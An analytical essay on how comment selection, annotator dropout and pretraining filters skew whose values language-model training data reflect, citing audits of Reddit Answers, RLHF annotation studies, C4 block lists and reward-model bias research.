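Some systems use forum comments without any further training on them. Reddit Answers, the site's generative search feature, answers a question by retrieving posts and comments and combining them into one reply. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) audited it with 10,000 questions based on real posts from 20 subreddits that offer advice or support. They asked each question three times and downloaded the discussions that Reddit Answers drew on, which contained 14.68 million comments.

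| | Comments chosen for an answer | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Median score percentile within the discussion | 0.91 | 0.45 (comments passed over) |
| Score of zero or below | 0.53% | 5.1% (all comments fetched) |
| Direct replies to the post | 92% | 53% (all comments) |
| Median delay after the post | 1.2 hours | 5.9 hours (the remaining comments) |

This selection comes on top of silence, moderation and voting, and its retention ratio multiplies theirs. The figures in the second row imply that comments with positive scores were about 10 times as likely to be selected as the rest. Suppose votes on the invented forum have left 5% of the surviving approving posts and 30% of the surviving disapproving ones with scores of zero or below. A search system that favoured positive scores tenfold would then have a retention ratio of 1.31 between approving and disapproving posts, which would raise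 apparent approval from 73% to 78%. If it also favoured the highest positive scores, the gap could widen further.

High-scoring comments may also be better answers, so the audit doesn't prove that the system selects them because of their scores. The researchers compared comments within the same discussion, and their main results held when they checked how much of the results unmeasured relevance could explain.

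An increase of one standard deviation in a comment's formality also raised its odds of selection by 49%, while an equal increase in the language of personal experience lowered them by 21%. Scores and position explained only about 37% of the effect of personal language. The rewriting then removed most of the remaining personal language, cutting words such as "I" and "my" from 3.3% of the text in the quoted comments to 0.06% in the answers. Someone who asks what a treatment is like may therefore receive general advice with little sign that it came from patients' own experiences.

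### Annotators whom developers drop and annotators who quit

Developers have to model the silence of users who never click thumbs up or thumbs down, but they can choose which paid annotators to keep. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often give answers without having a real preference. One annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Letting annotators abstain might prevent some of these ratings. Developers can also drop annotators who seem inconsistent, but this can change which values the data reflect.

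In a dataset where 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts on a 100-point scale, the less consistent half gave ratings 13.2 points lower than the more consistent half. Dropping the less consistent raters would therefore raise the overall average by about half that amount. Ghafouri and colleagues report that dropping them also flipped the majority judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts.

That percentage may be too high because it seems to combine two counts. In the simulated panels of five people, 17 prompts changed category when only the more consistent half of the annotators took part, and 11 did when only the less consistent half took part. Together, these would be 18.6% of 150 prompts. If the dataset has 150 prompts, dropping the less consistent half changed the category of about 11% of them.

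The measure of inconsistency matters more. The researchers measured it as how much a person's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, relative to how much they varied in general. Someone who gives instructions for self-harm a 95 and a request for safety advice a 10 will seem less consistent than someone who gives everything about self-harm a 90, even if both would repeat their ratings exactly. A developer who drops the first person loses a more permissive and perhaps more discerning view. Reweighting can't restore that view unless the developer has kept the ratings. The researchers leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

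Other annotators leave by choice. *Annotator in the Loop* (2024) found that toxic content distressed annotators and reduced the time they were willing to work, so the people most upset by abuse may label the least of it. In *Hotter and Colder* (2025), a study of Icelandic blog comments, 170 annotators supplied an average of 114 labels each, but a median of only 27.5. The paper also reports that participation fell for tasks later in the sequence, and lists this as a possible source of bias.

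*WarBias* (2026) provides more direct evidence. Its annotators accepted or rejected test items about stereotypes of displaced people and veterans. The six annotators who reviewed at least 40 items rejected fewer overall. Each of them also rejected fewer items after their twentieth than before it, so fatigue or practice explains part of the difference. Stricter annotators stopping early may also have contributed, but six people are too few to show how much of the difference fatigue or practice explains.

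When some people label more comments than others, a developer can give each person the same total weight. Suppose 50 sensitive annotators label 50 comments each and call 60% of them harmful, while 50 tolerant annotators label 150 similar comments each and call 40% harmful. Pooling the labels gives a harmful rate of 45%, but weighting the people equally gives 50%. Equal weighting doesn't account for anyone who quit before labelling a comment.

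### Filters on pretraining text

Crude filters on pretraining text remove some groups' language more than others'. The creators of C4, a large collection of web pages, discarded pages containing words on a block list. *Data Caricatures* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Dodge and colleagues, which found that the list disproportionately removed African American Language. The list also removed harmless writing by gay and transgender people and by sex educators. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering most kinds of questions.

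More recent studies suggest that these problems persist. *Data Caricatures* found that African American Language is often underrepresented and misrepresented in modern open collections. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters they described. The filters reduced harmful text but also made vulnerable groups more underrepresented.

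*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested four pretraining filters and three guardrails, which are models that screen what a chatbot receives or produces. A block list of sexual vocabulary flagged 77% of sentences that mentioned transgender people and 49% of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. All three guardrails showed similar gaps, so a chatbot might see few sentences that mention transgender people in training and then be blocked from producing them.

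The sample contained only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so these percentages are not overall removal rates. Another filter, a list of slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than the comparison group. Human annotators would have kept 88.5% of the flagged sentences they reviewed, but there were only two annotators, and the researchers had deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed. A sentence about a group may not come from one of its members, so the study doesn't measure whose opinions the filters removed.

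### Whether later training hides the filter

These losses may still matter after later training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that some of what a model learns in pretraining remains. They compared ten reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma-based models tended to favour words about love and relationships.

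The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical preference data. With 77,000 pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. About 100,000 pairs largely removed it, but did not close the gap between either model and a third, Qwen. Another team's models still had a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though that team's training method may have helped to preserve it. These results do not show that filters caused the differences, because Llama and Gemma differ in many other ways.

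*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) provides a more controlled comparison, varying how pretraining text portrayed AI systems. Models trained on favourable portrayals remained better aligned than the baseline after the same later training, which included 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. The choice of pretraining text can therefore have lasting effects, although text about AI may influence a model's behaviour more than forum posts about other subjects would.

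*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to think that later training matters more than pretraining. The researchers tracked the positions that Llama and Qwen models took on topics such as immigration. Training on example conversations changed these positions quickly. When a small Llama model was trained on real chatbot conversations, its probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and neared its peak within the first tenth of training. Training the same model on a synthetic set of instructions instead made it more supportive of immigration. Further training on preference pairs usually changed the models' positions little. But the researchers didn't vary the pretraining text, so they couldn't compare its influence with that of the conversations.

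Preference pairs had little effect because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets usually expressed nearly the same values. When Bhatia and colleagues built pairs with clearly different values, preference training did change the models' positions. A filtered forum could easily produce pairs with too little difference in values, and a model trained on them would learn mostly about style. If 95% of surviving posts approve of a proposal, fewer than one random pair in ten contains both an approving and a disapproving post, compared with one in two when the posts are evenly divided.

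### Why some filtering is desirable

Developers have good reasons to filter some content. A program that posts the same advertisement 1,000 times has no values, and removing its posts brings the data closer to the members' views. Abuse is a harder case because an insult may express a sincere opinion. But a model that learns to imitate a forum will pick up the insult along with the opinion, and most members may not want insults in their forum or from their chatbot.

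Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, argue that later training can't completely suppress toxicity, so developers should clean the original training text. Their method rewrites toxic passages while trying to preserve the meaning. This could suit a forum better than deletion, because an angry post against the proposal would become a polite post against it. Someone would still have to check that the rewriting didn't soften the disapproval as well.

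Deleting all toxic text from the training data may not be the best way to make a model polite. Li and colleagues trained small language models on the same clean web text, then added between 0% and 25% from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. Models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic language at first, but they also represented toxicity more distinctly from other concepts. When the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to suppress toxicity, models trained on some 4chan text produced less toxic output than models trained on none, though too much reversed the benefit. The experiment did not test whether the models reflected anyone's values.

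### Training on a forum before and after moderation

A direct test would start with three identical copies of a model. Researchers would train the first on every post a forum received and the second on only the posts that survived moderation. They would train the third on the same number of posts as the second, chosen at random from the full set, to check that any difference didn't come from having less text. They would then put the same questions to all three models and to a random sample of the forum's members, including members who never post.

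In the invented forum, a model that exactly reproduced the balance of its training posts would approve of the proposal 67% of the time if trained on the posts before moderation, and 73% if trained on those left after it. The survey would show that 50% of members approve. The two models could agree closely and both be wrong about the members, because most of the error comes from members who stay silent. Training a fourth model on some members' survey answers, and comparing its answers with those of other members, would show whether collecting the missing views helps.

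The researchers would then give all the models the same later training and repeat the questions. If the differences disappeared and the answers matched the survey, the filter would not matter for this purpose. But the differences could also disappear because every model had learned to give neutral answers, as the Llama model did on immigration, in which case later training would have hidden the filter's effect without recovering the members' values.

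A gap of 6 points could arise by chance in a single training run, so the researchers would need several runs and preferably several forums.
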